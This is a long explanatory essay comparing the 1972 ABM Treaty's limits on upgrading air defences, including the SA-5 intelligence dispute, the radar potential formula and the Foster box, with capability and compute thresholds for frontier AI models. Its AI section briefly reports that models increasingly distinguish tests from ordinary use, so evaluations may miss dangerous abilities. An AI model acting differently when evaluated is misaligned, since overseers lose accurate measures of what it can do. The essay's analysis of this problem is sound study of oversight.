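# Capability limits and gradual upgrades: air defences under the ABM Treaty and thresholds for frontier AI

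## Why is it hard to limit a system that improves in small steps?

A capability limit restricts what a technical system may be able to do. It is harder to apply than a limit on numbers, such as a cap on a country's missiles, because people can't count an ability and must test for it or infer it from the system's design. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles and promised not to give their air defences the ability to counter those missiles. Companies that build advanced AI models, and a few governments, now write related limits. Some require further safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Others use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

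In both air defence and AI, engineers keep improving the systems that the rules permit. Each improvement usually has an ordinary purpose and seems to change the previous version only slightly, but enough of them together can produce the ability that the rules were meant to restrict.

### Why two rivals limited their own defences

A ballistic missile burns its engines at the start of its flight and then coasts to its target. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 km and burns its engines for three to five minutes. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then travels through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Strategic missiles, which are meant to deliver nuclear weapons to the other side's homeland,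 also include those launched from submarines, some of which fly shorter distances. The 1972 ABM Treaty applied to defences against "strategic ballistic missiles" but never defined the term.

A country may agree not to defend itself against such weapons for the sake of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. McNamara used "first-strike capability" to mean the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. A country whose enemy has that power can no longer deter an attack.

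A mediocre defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could matter a great deal to a country that strikes first. By McNamara's figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry. If all 2,200 were launched, a Soviet defence would have to stop more than four in five to keep the number arriving below 400. If a Soviet surprise attack had already destroyed three-quarters of them, the defence would face only 550 and would need to stop a little over a quarter.

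McNamara added that planners must assume "a worst plausible case". So if a planner cannot tell whether the other side's anti-aircraft missiles could stop some warheads, the cautious course is to assume they could and build more weapons.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), issued on the day of McNamara's speech, records the fear that a heavy American defence would lead to an arms race by giving the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had rejected this kind of reasoning when McNamara put it to him earlier that year, but within a few years both governments were negotiating limits. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) recounts that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made a similar case for the treaty to Congress in June 1972,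 arguing that a ceiling on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles.

Kissinger had thought otherwise in May 1969, when he told Nixon in a memorandum that Burr reproduces that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. Congress's reluctance to pay for a large system did much to change the White House's position. Supporters of missile defence, then and later, argued that partial protection is better than none. The American Physical Society gives a reason to doubt this for nuclear weapons: one warhead on a large city could kill a million people, so a defence protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals react to it from the start.

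The treaty let each side defend two small areas, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one. According to the summary *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, under this bargain neither country challenged the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

### Where air defence meets missile defence

The ABM Treaty defines an ABM system as the interceptors, launchers and radars meant to destroy strategic missiles or their warheads in flight. A surface-to-air missile (SAM) is a ground-launched missile for shooting down aircraft. Like an ABM interceptor, it needs a launcher and a radar to find the target and guide the missile towards it.

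Aircraft are large and relatively slow, and they fly below about 30 km, while warheads are small and come down from space. The American Physical Society puts the speed of ICBM warheads at more than 7 km per second, which is more than 28 times the speed of a bomber flying at 900 km per hour. A defence against warheads therefore has to react sooner, with faster-accelerating interceptors and longer-range radars. But these are differences of degree, and an engineer who wants only to stop faster or stealthier aircraft will need some of the same improvements.

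A ballistic missile with a range of about 1,000 km travels at roughly 3 km per second, much faster than an aircraft but much slower than an ICBM warhead. The treaty permitted defences against such shorter-range missiles, known as theatre missile defence, partly because the United States wanted to keep the option of protecting Europe. The parties therefore had a lawful reason to build systems with capabilities between those of the permitted air defences and the restricted ABM systems.

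The American Patriot system was built to shoot down aircraft, but by 1986 the army was testing it against a short-range missile, and in the 1991 Gulf War it faced Iraqi missiles with a range of about 600 km. It did badly in that war, and the American Physical Society cites a congressional investigation that found little evidence of more than a few hits. In 2017 a Patriot battery defending Riyadh fired five interceptors at one incoming missile, but the warhead got past them and exploded at the airport. More recent proposals would upgrade THAAD, an American system for use against shorter-range missiles, to attempt to stop ICBM warheads.

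An upgrade can be much more capable on paper than in practice. A rival government has trouble judging the difference from outside, so it has reason to plan as if the upgrade works.

Radars widened the overlap between air defence and missile defence. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, without turning an antenna, and can follow many objects at once. When the Department of State (1972) submitted the treaty to President Nixon, it explained that a sufficiently powerful radar of this type would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" even if its owner had built it for air defence or air traffic control. Such a radar would have the restricted ability from the start, without any upgrade.

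For years before the treaty, American officials had worried that the Soviet Union would improve its air defences until they could stop strategic missiles, a risk they called "SAM upgrade". In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that, besides the missile defence around Moscow, the Soviet Union had begun deploying a second type of system, "which may have an ABM capability".

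Three months after the signing, Major General Lew Allen explained in the Department of the Air Force's *SALT Verification* (1972) why it would be hard to identify an ABM system "masquerading as a SAM". Soviet crews often tested operational SAMs without sending telemetry, the radio signals that report how a missile is performing, so its absence would give the United States no ground for protest. Photographs would help little unless the buildings for storing nuclear warheads were recognisable. Allen had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was arguing for the value of an intelligence programme he directed, but his point about telemetry still holds.

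### How an AI model changes after training

A general-purpose AI model, which can write text, produce software and answer questions on many subjects, is a large network of simple processing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In training, an algorithm runs very large amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

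That expense makes the first training run a large and fairly visible event, and so a natural point at which to apply a rule. But developers keep changing a model afterwards. This work is generally called post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining a model for specific tasks after its main training. One common form is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than was used to train it originally. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on thousands of solved programming problems. This changes the weights, so the result is strictly speaking a new model, although it may keep the old name.

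Scaffolding is software around a model that supplies tools, memory, planning steps or several working copies, without changing the model's weights. A model that might otherwise stop after writing a program can use scaffolding to run it, read the error message, correct the fault and try again, keeping notes as it goes. Users can also let a model do more computation before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more initial training. A rule based only on the first training run will therefore not cover a growing part of the change.

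A model's abilities are also hard to measure. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do by wording questions well, supplying tools and allowing many attempts, a process called elicitation. If weak elicitation produces a low score, that score is poor evidence of what a more determined user could get from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in practice. Tests often overstate how useful a model will be in real work, because real work is messier. They could also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

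One reason to set thresholds is that useful and harmful abilities overlap, much as air and missile defence do. A model that writes working software can also help to write malware. Another reason is that early action may prove mistaken, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A threshold is a compromise between the two, because a developer or legislature decides in advance what level of ability would justify more protection, and everyone can carry on below that level. Several developers had to make this kind of judgement in 2025, when they released models with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks.

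### How small steps get past a limit

Suppose an interceptor works against targets moving at 3 km per second, and each upgrade raises that speed by 10%. The ninth upgrade takes it past 7 km per second, into the speed range of ICBM warheads. If the rule requires a fresh examination only when a new version is at least 20% better than the last one, no upgrade triggers it. If inspectors instead compare each version with the original, the second upgrade triggers an examination, because two 10% increases compound to 21%. Whether the rule works therefore depends on the baseline, the earlier version against which inspectors measure the change.

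Real systems improve unevenly. An interceptor needs a radar of matching capability, as the Patriot's failures suggest, and an AI model may improve greatly at programming but little at anything else. This unevenness makes it harder for the person applying the rule to predict when a system will cross the limit.

So far only the system has moved. A limit can drift in other ways too, and they call for different remedies.

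When the system itself improves, the remedy is to test it again. A developer might test a model, find it poor at breaking into computers, and then fine-tune it on security software and connect it to tools. The test result is still accurate for the earlier version but may be quite wrong for the one now in use.

The standard for judging a system can also change while the system stays the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* notes that the treaty contained no precise dividing line between ABM systems and theatre missile defence, so officials had to draw one. Soon after 1972, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told contractors to consult the department before planning tests against high-altitude targets faster than two to four km per second. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration proposed a line at 5 km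 per second. A test against a target moving at 4.5 km per second would have needed a special review under Foster's instruction but been permitted under the Clinton proposal. More testing would not resolve this, because the dispute is over what a test result means.

Finally, people can reinterpret a limit or rewrite it. In the 1980s President Reagan wanted to develop space-based missile defences, which the treaty appeared to forbid. Lawyers in his administration found a permissive reading that would allow them, and it became official policy without any change to the text. The Clinton administration later restored the narrow reading, as Burr records, though neither decision had much to do with the hardware.

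### Two kinds of promise

One weakness of comparing the treaty to AI thresholds is that a treaty between rival states is a different kind of promise from a company's own policy. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave something up in return for the other's restraint, and each watched the other with satellites. The Department of State described a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise a doubtful case. Neither government could amend the text alone. Either could withdraw, as the United States did in 2002, but only openly and with six months' notice.

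A company that adopts a safety framework usually sets the threshold, tests the model and judges the result itself, and it can revise the framework without a rival's consent. Competitors may gain if it delays a release, but they have promised nothing in exchange. Laws fall between a treaty and a voluntary framework because they bind a company from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that a small number of regulatory regimes had begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties, while most remained voluntary. Gradual improvement poses a similar technical problem in all these cases, but they differ in who can object when a limit begins to move. The Soviet Union rejected Reagan's reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty, but a company's own policy has no other party to object in this way.

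## Why could American intelligence not agree on what the Soviet SA-5 was for?

Besides the system around Moscow, McNamara worried about a second Soviet defence system, named after Tallinn in Soviet Estonia, where American reconnaissance had photographed a launch site. The photographs did not settle what the missiles were for. The title of CIA's one-page photographic record, *AMM/SAM Launch Complex Tallinn, USSR* (1964), includes both possibilities, anti-missile missile (AMM) and surface-to-air missile (SAM). Later that year, photo interpreters compared the site with installations at a Soviet test centre and kept the double label in NPIC's *Comparison of Tallinn AMM/SAM Launch Complex With Elements of SSATC* (1964).

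American agencies argued for the rest of the decade about the "Tallinn system", which they renamed the SA-5 in 1967. According to Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, analysts disagreed while using the same data, and better collection had given them more data to interpret differently.

American intelligence disagreed partly because "what is it for?" covered three questions: what the SA-5's designers had built it to do, what it could do as deployed, and what it could do if the Soviet Union modified it. An official could give a reassuring answer to one and a worrying answer to another.

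### The estimates of 1965 to 1968

The dispute appears throughout a series of National Intelligence Estimates, which the Director of Central Intelligence issued on behalf of all the agencies. Officials who disagreed with the text could add their views in footnotes.

In CIA's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (November 1965), the majority judged that the new system was probably a SAM with several times the range of the SA-2, the standard Soviet air-defence missile, but could not rule out missile defence. Lieutenant General Joseph Carroll, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and the intelligence chiefs of the Army and Air Force thought missile defence was the more likely purpose. The Navy's intelligence chief and the director of the National Security Agency leaned towards a SAM but thought it too early to be confident.

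The suspicion arose partly from an earlier system that the Soviet Union began building around Leningrad in 1960. The CIA estimate describes that system as probably meant to stop both aircraft and a small number of simple ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union abandoned it before completing its three complexes, then began installing the new system there. Analysts had to decide whether the replacement had the same double purpose.

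A year later the split was much the same. In *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*, Helms (1966) leaned towards air defence because of the system's equipment and deployment pattern, but could not rule out missile defence. The State Department, the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Security Agency agreed with him. The DIA, the Army and the Air Force still thought an ABM system with some ability to shoot down aircraft was more likely. The 1966 estimate therefore assessed the system in both roles.

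By late 1967 the majority had become more confident. In that year's estimate, also titled *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, they counted more than 40 complexes, twice as many as a year earlier. They thought the SA-5 could probably counter strategic missiles only in "the limited self-defense role" that any high-performance SAM could play. They also thought the Soviets were unlikely to convert it for missile defence, because that would require target data from other systems, a new fire-control system and radar, and a new missile, leaving little of the original except the launchers and sites.

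Carroll dissented again, but his position had changed a good deal. He was now highly confident that the system had an air-defence mission, and he thought it unlikely that the version being deployed had an ABM capability. He objected that the majority claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed and paid too little attention to what the system might become.

According to Carroll, an SA-5 site with suitable nuclear warheads, computers and fire control could defend itself and places within about 37 km against the American warheads then in service. If it also received data from long-range radars through a central command system, it could help defend a wider area. Only about 30 of the complexes could do this, and only against attacks from the north and north-west. If an attacker destroyed the radars, the complexes would have local defence at most. Carroll also gave weight to the long time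 that had passed without tangible evidence of these additions.

The table sets out how the majority and the dissenting officials answered the three questions in 1967.

| | Designed for | Ability as deployed | Ability after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Aircraft and the missiles they launch | Self-defence against strategic missiles | Conversion unlikely |
| DIA (Carroll) | Air defence, though an ABM role not excluded | ABM capability unlikely | Local defence, then limited area defence |
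| Army (Franklin) | Too little evidence to say | Local defence everywhere, area defence where long-range radars help | Considerable room for growth |
| Navy (Fluckey) | No separate view | Negligible against ballistic missiles | No separate view |
| Air Force (Thomas) | Probably both aircraft and ballistic missiles | Area missile defence, even without the main long-range radars | Expected new radars to add warning of submarine-launched missiles |

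Carroll and Major General Jack Thomas of the Air Force both dissented, but Carroll's view of the SA-5's present capability was closer to the majority's than to Thomas's.

In October 1968 the majority moved towards Carroll's wording. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968) judged it unlikely that the SA-5 already had an ABM capability, "although the state of available evidence does not permit us to exclude" it, which was nearly the phrase Carroll had used in his dissent the year before. It also judged later modification for an ABM role unlikely. This time the DIA did not dissent, but the Army and Air Force did. The Soviet Union by then had some 60 SA-5 complexes, and the analysts expected about 100 to be in operation by 1973.

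### What the evidence could and could not show

The SA-5 sites formed a barrier across the approaches to the European part of the Soviet Union, with others near selected targets. This suited a defence against bombers carrying air-to-surface missiles, because such bombers are best stopped before they come within launching range. But ICBMs from the United States would also approach from the north and north-west, so the siting showed where the Soviet Union expected an attack to come from but not which kind of attack it expected. CIA analysts judged in 1965 that an ABM system at these sites would have to defend a wide area by firing barrages of interceptors above the atmosphere.

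Oddly, the SA-5 seemed no better than older SAMs against low-flying aircraft, although American bomber crews had been practising low-level attacks for years. The majority's explanation was that it was meant to counter fast, high-flying aircraft and missiles launched from a distance, which the older SAMs handled badly. Thomas was not satisfied, because he thought the Soviet Union was deploying more radars than the threat from aircraft could explain. His argument assumed that Soviet planners saw that threat much as he did.

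Some of the majority's better evidence came from the interceptor itself. It appeared to have delta wings, and wings steer a missile only where there is air, so they concluded that it was meant to work inside the atmosphere. They estimated the SA-5's range at about 140 km against targets flying at up to Mach 3 and at altitudes of up to 30 km. Mach 3 at that height is roughly 0.9 km per second, and an ICBM warhead is nearly eight times as fast.

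Carroll and Thomas each calculated that the missile could climb to about 185 km, or reach a point about 280 km away at an altitude of about 93 km. Thomas took these figures as a sign that it could intercept warheads in space, while Carroll thought it poorly suited to an ABM role. The figures were consistent with both views because they showed where the missile could go, but not whether it could find an incoming warhead there. A nuclear explosive would reduce the need for accuracy, but discovering one on the SA-5 would not have settled the question, since the majority thought the missile might carry a nuclear warhead for use against aircraft.

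Each group of six launchers had its own radar for tracking targets and guiding missiles, and ordinary air-defence radars provided early warning. Most analysts thought the sites would need help from much larger radars to defend a wide area against missiles. The Soviet Union was building two types of these, which American analysts called Hen House and Dog House, the latter near Moscow. Two Hen House installations, on the Kola Peninsula and the Baltic coast, faced the routes that American ICBMs would take.

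Everyone agreed that the large radars existed, but they also served the Moscow ABM system and tracked satellites, so their existence did not show that they sent data to the SA-5 sites. Thomas accepted that an ABM role would need a national command system and communications links, and he wrote that the evidence neither proved nor disproved that the Soviet Union had them. Soviet air-defence forces were installing new cable and microwave links anyway, and seeing such a link would not reveal what data it carried.

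Stevens (1968), a CIA analyst, explained in *'Foretesting' ABM Systems* why further analysis did not end the argument. Intercepted radar signals, scraps of telemetry and unclear photographs could narrow down what a weapon could physically do, but they could rarely show its purpose. If several missions remained possible, people would emphasise the threat that concerned them most, and then "there is sure to be hell to pay". Some intelligence reports offered explanations of why the Soviet Union had built the Tallinn system, but they contradicted one another, and none had a source credible enough to persuade the doubters.

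Stevens added that analysts tended to overrate foreign weapons, partly because planners assumed the worst, as McNamara had said they must. Analysts also expected foreign designers to behave rationally by American standards, so they could respond to a plain engineering mistake by looking for a sinister purpose.

### Did the answer matter to American forces?

Wood (1969), in *Discussion of U.S. Intelligence Needs on Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)*, argued that most of this intelligence would change little. Colonel Wood, who worked in the office of the Secretary of Defense, reasoned that overrating Soviet defences would lead the United States to build more weapons than it needed, while underrating them might cause deterrence to fail. Deterrence also depended on what Soviet leaders believed about their own defences, so proof that these would not work was of limited use unless Soviet leaders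 knew it too. Planners would therefore go on building forces that could beat a working defence.

By Wood's figures, nearly 2,900 reliable American missile warheads would have reached the Soviet long-range defences in 1976, even after a Soviet first strike. In the highest projection, the Soviet Union had about 650 reliable long-range interceptors to meet them. If the United States had learned before a war that the defences would not work at all, the expected number of Soviet deaths would have risen by only about 1%.

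Wood left the SA-5 out of his ABM totals and thought its conversion to an ABM system very unlikely. He still listed conversion among the few developments worth watching, because it could change the balance quickly. The others were reloadable launchers and a fast interceptor for last-minute defence.

By rough arithmetic, a full conversion would have been serious without making the Soviet Union safe from retaliation. A hundred complexes, each with three sites of six launchers, would have 1,800 launchers, about twice the 884 long-range ABM launchers in the highest projection for 1976. Even if each of these launchers and the 650 other interceptors stopped one warhead, more than 400 warheads would still get through. This estimate favours the defence by assuming that every shot hits and that the attacker uses no decoys, but it leaves out reloading.

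The chairman of the ABM study for which Wood wrote the paper found its tone reasonable but thought analysts would need detailed evidence to notice even the few changes Wood considered important. In the chairman's view, collecting that evidence might take about as much effort as the programme Wood was criticising.

### The case for missiles with several warheads

The United States expected to have so many warheads partly because of the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. By Wood's count, a Poseidon submarine missile with MIRVs could use up ten Soviet interceptors, while the older Polaris A-3 could use up one.

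Fear of Soviet defences helped to justify ways of getting past them. The *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, said that the United States was speeding up the deployment of penetration aids, such as decoys, because Soviet defences might stop a substantial part of its missile force. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes the Pentagon's John Foster telling a congressional committee in 1969 that he was still concerned about the Tallinn system and the possible conversion of its interceptors. The previous autumn, the intelligence agencies had called such a conversion unlikely but had not ruled it out. That was enough for Foster, who wanted to hedge against a larger Soviet defence.

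Historians and former officials disagree about how much this fear mattered. *The Origin of MIRV* argues that the main motive was to hit more targets. Foster told Congress that the idea arose in 1961–62, when planners found they had more targets than Minuteman missiles, and that its use against missile defences came later. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, testified that Congress was funding the work before the United States knew about the Moscow system.

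The physicist Richard Garwin recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs in case the Soviet Union built an ABM system, and that the military wanted more warheads to destroy more targets. MIRVs also helped McNamara resist the Joint Chiefs' requests for an American ABM system and many more ICBMs. Herbert York, a physicist who studied the technical history of the MIRV programme, traced it to several separate military requirements. SIPRI's *The Origins of MIRV* (1973) presents the weapon as so closely tied to the wider arms race that it would be hard to control separately.

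The dispute over the SA-5 is unlikely to have started the American MIRV programme, though earlier worries about Soviet defences may have contributed. The Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for both Minuteman and Poseidon in the autumn of 1964, a year before the estimate that recorded the split over Tallinn. The dispute gave supporters another reason to continue, but they already had a strong one, the number of targets. This fits Garwin's recollection that the United States did not seriously consider giving up its MIRVs in 1972, when the ABM Treaty removed the threat of large Soviet defences.

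### The SA-5 after the treaty

*Soviet Strategic Defenses*, the estimate of late 1972, described Soviet defences against ballistic missiles as "negligible", and its summary treated the SA-5 only as an air-defence weapon. The agencies were now concerned about how the Soviet Union would respond to the short-range attack missile, a small, fast new American weapon launched from bombers. Among existing Soviet defences, only an SA-5 with a nuclear warhead might have a slight chance of stopping it.

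Soviet engineers thus had an ordinary air-defence reason to improve their SAMs. But Article VI of the treaty now forbade upgrading SAMs to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and the analysts noted that any improvement would have to avoid "giving the appearance" of such an upgrade. For years they had been unable to agree on the SA-5's purpose from what they could observe of it, and SA-5 radar activity during Soviet missile tests in 1973 and 1974 soon raised the question again.

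## What did the 1972 treaty say about upgrading air defences?

When American and Soviet negotiators drafted the ABM Treaty in 1971 and 1972, they needed a rule for systems like the SA-5, whose purpose American analysts had argued about for years. Each country promised only that it would not turn its air defences into missile defences. The negotiators chose not to limit the number of SAMs or their performance against aircraft.

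### What counted as an ABM system

In Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each side promised not to build a missile defence of its whole territory or "provide a base" for one. Article II defined an ABM system by its function, which was to counter "strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". The elements include warheads that have separated from their missile. It added that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

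In September 1971, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, why they needed a functional definition. According to Burr's summary of the conversation, Smith warned that without one the two sides might believe they had limited ABM systems and then discover that they "had only limited launchers, interceptors, and radars". Either side could then build a missile defence out of something else, such as lasers.

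A definition of the whole system is little help in classifying a single missile from a photograph. Article II therefore counted a missile as an ABM interceptor if its owner had built and deployed it "for an ABM role" or if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The same criteria applied to radars. The SA-5 dispute shows why purpose alone would have been a weak criterion, but a test happens at a particular place and time, so the other side has some chance of observing it.

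Because of the words "of a type", if the Soviet Union tested one SA-5 in an ABM mode, every SA-5 would count as an ABM interceptor under the treaty. The Department of State explained that their launchers would also count as ABM launchers. Article III originally allowed each country 200 deployed ABM launchers, and a hundred SA-5 complexes would have about 1,800, so a single test could have put most of the force over the limit. Only tests after the treaty was signed on 26 May 1972 counted.

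### The promise not to upgrade

Article VI(a) covered missiles, launchers and radars that were not ABM components. Each side promised that it would not make this equipment capable of stopping strategic missiles. It also promised to carry out no tests of the equipment "in an ABM mode". The Department of State gave modifying surface-to-air missiles as its example of what the first promise would rule out.

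A country could break that promise in a workshop by fitting a different warhead or guidance computer without a flight test, and its rival might never find out. Article XII prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites and other means of observation, but it did not require either country to change its existing "construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A country that already modified missiles indoors could therefore continue to do so.

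The ban on testing air defences against strategic ballistic missiles was narrower than the ban on giving them the capability to counter such missiles, and it was easier to check. It also made the capability ban more useful, because commanders are unlikely to rely on a missile defence they have never tried against a realistic target. But a rival that plans for the worst may still assume that an untested upgrade would work.

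Article VI(a) set no minimum size of change and no baseline, so ten small improvements that together let a SAM stop strategic missiles would violate it just as one large improvement would. In principle, a country could not evade the ban by upgrading gradually. But someone had to decide when a SAM had acquired the forbidden ability, and the treaty gave no method for doing so.

### Why radars carried so much of the burden

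Factories could produce interceptors out of sight and store them until needed, but the large radars that missile defences then required took years to build and were hard to hide from satellites. By limiting radars, each side hoped to get several years' warning if the other began building a nationwide defence.

Radar limits also mattered for the SA-5. Carroll, the DIA director, thought that even a modified version would need data from long-range radars to defend a wide area.

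Under Article VI(b), a country could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar in that position can detect approaching missiles but is badly placed to follow warheads over the interior, where interceptors would need guidance. It is also exposed to attack. An analyst could check a radar's position and direction from photographs without having to judge its owner's intentions. The rule did not apply to existing radars, so the Soviet Union kept its Hen House radars.

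The negotiators added a numerical limit in a separate document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Neither side would deploy a phased-array radar with a "potential" above three million, apart from some exceptions. The formula was:

potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

Suppose an air-defence radar emits 10,000 watts on average and has an antenna of 100 square metres. Its potential is one million. If each upgrade adds 10% to both the power and the area, the potential grows by 21% each time. It reaches about 2.6 million after five upgrades and 3.1 million after six, which is over the limit, so the owner may not deploy the sixth version. The limit works however small the steps are, because each version is compared with the same number, not with the previous version.

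The formula suited the problem because potential governs how well a radar can search. For a fixed area of sky and search time, the distance at which a radar can find a target varies with the fourth root of both the radar's potential and the target's radar reflection. If a radar can find an aircraft at 400 km, it can find a warhead with one-hundredth of the aircraft's reflection at only about 126 km. At 7 km per second, the warhead would cover that distance in 18 seconds. Finding the warhead at 400 km would take a hundred times the potential, which would require a much larger antenna, much more power or both.

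The figure of three million came from an American radar, the Missile Site Radar under construction in North Dakota. The two sides agreed that its potential "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million", so they had a common standard without having to measure the radar jointly. Radars below that figure could also be useful for missile defence. Article III allowed up to 18 ABM radars with less potential than the Missile Site Radar at a site defending ICBMs.

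The exceptions weakened the limit in a different way. A radar could exceed three million if it was for tracking objects in space or verifying arms agreements. Two identical radars might therefore have a different legal status depending on their stated purpose, whereas the limit otherwise applied regardless of purpose.

### Why the main phrases had no definition

The treaty does not define a capability "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or testing "in an ABM mode". The negotiating record suggests that vague wording suited both governments, although neither wanted it throughout the treaty.

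The American draft of July 1971 already contained limits on SAM upgrades and phased-array radars. When the delegations adjourned that September, their joint draft still had brackets marking disagreement over the Article II definitions and the radar limits. Burr suggests that the Soviet negotiators may have feared that references to interceptors would restrict their freedom to upgrade SAMs. Burr infers this from their objections, since Semenov talked mostly about verification. The inference is plausible because the Soviet Union had a very large air-defence force and good reason to keep improving it against American bombers.

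The United States had its own reason to avoid a strict line, which was to keep the option of theatre missile defence in Europe. A low limit on the speed or range of permitted targets would have restricted that option, but with a high limit Soviet engineers would have known how far they could improve their SAMs without breaking the treaty.

Strategic missiles would have been hard to define precisely, even for negotiators who wanted to. Lin (1990) observed in *Rationalized Speed/altitude Thresholds for ABM Testing* that range is a reasonable test for missiles launched from a country's own territory, but not for those launched from submarines, which can sail close to an enemy's coast. The Soviet SS-N-5 submarine missile had a range of only 1,400 km and reached about 3.5 km per second. A theatre missile with the same range would be much the same target, so no single speed threshold could have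 kept SAMs from intercepting any strategic missile while allowing defences against every theatre missile. The United States and Russia did adopt a numerical dividing line in 1997, based on interceptor speed (Congressional Research Service, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation*).

### The American statement on testing

On 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing, the American delegation told the Soviet delegation how it understood the phrase "tested in an ABM mode". It wanted to stop either side from testing air-defence equipment for missile defence, without interfering with tests of permitted ABM components or with ordinary air-defence tests. It gave these examples of events that would count:

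| Component | Event that would count as a test in an ABM mode |
|---|---|
| Launcher | It launches an ABM interceptor |
| Interceptor missile | It flies against a target whose flight path resembles that of a strategic missile |
| Interceptor missile | It flies in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range |
| Interceptor missile | It climbs too high for the targets that air defences are meant to stop |
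| Radar | It measures a strategic-type test target during re-entry |
| Radar | It takes measurements in conjunction with a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range |

With these criteria, analysts could judge a test without knowing what the testers intended. For example, Carroll and Thomas had calculated that the SA-5 could climb to about 185 km, while aircraft fly below about 30 km. A test flight to 185 km would have counted under the criteria even without a target.

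The statement exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation, which follow a test missile in case it strays off course or measure how it performs. The exemption was reasonable, since every test range needs such radars, but it meant that judging compliance again depended on a radar's purpose. An air-defence radar switched on during a missile test might be in use to develop its ability to track warheads or to help run the range.

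The Soviet Union did not have to follow the American testing criteria because it had not agreed to them. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* lists them as a unilateral American statement. By contrast, it lists the scope of the ban on mobile ABM systems as a common understanding. In January 1972 the Americans asked whether that ban ruled out all launchers and radars that were not of permanent, fixed types, and on 13 April the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding on this matter". The Americans had put forward their testing criteria six days before that reply, but the document records no similar Soviet response to them.

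The statement still warned the Soviet Union which tests were likely to cause a protest, and it would have been awkward for the United States to carry out tests that it had publicly described as violations. But if the Americans objected to a test, Soviet officials could answer that they had never accepted the criteria. The two governments did not agree on a definition until 1978.

An earlier American statement had the same weakness. In July 1970 the delegation said that the United States would regard any increase in the SAM defences around Hen House radars as "inconsistent with an agreement". The signed treaty contained no such rule, so the Soviet Union could add SAMs there without breaking any promise.

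### Foster's guidance to contractors

American engineers needed to know which of their own tests might cause problems under the treaty. An instruction from John Foster gave them a rough guide. It required consulting the Pentagon before planning tests against targets that exceeded two to four km per second and an altitude of 40 km. People later called these limits the "Foster box" because they form a box on a graph of speed against altitude.

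According to Lin, the box described tests that were not in an ABM mode. Officials assumed that a test inside it had nothing to do with strategic missiles. They reviewed tests outside it case by case, so those tests were not automatically illegal. This made the box a re-evaluation trigger, a rule for deciding when to look more closely. Such a rule can be strict because catching a harmless test only leads to a review.

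The box may have been very strict. Lin reports that it applied to the target's greatest speed and altitude during its flight, rather than at the moment of interception. On an efficient path, a short-range ballistic missile climbs to about a quarter of its range. A target missile flying more than about 160 km would therefore rise above 40 km, even at a speed well under two km per second.

The numbers are also uncertain. Some accounts put the speed limit at two km per second, others at two to four, and the exact boundaries were still classified when Lin wrote in 1990. The difference matters because the SS-N-5, a Soviet strategic missile, had a top speed of about 3.5 km per second. If the limit was four, engineers could test against a target that fast without a review on grounds of speed.

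The guidance was never an official American interpretation of the treaty, and the United States never formally presented it to the Soviet Union. However, Foster had discussed it at the Senate hearings on the treaty. Some senators later argued that this made it part of a shared understanding between the Senate and the executive branch, but the Clinton administration disagreed.

### How much capability was too much?

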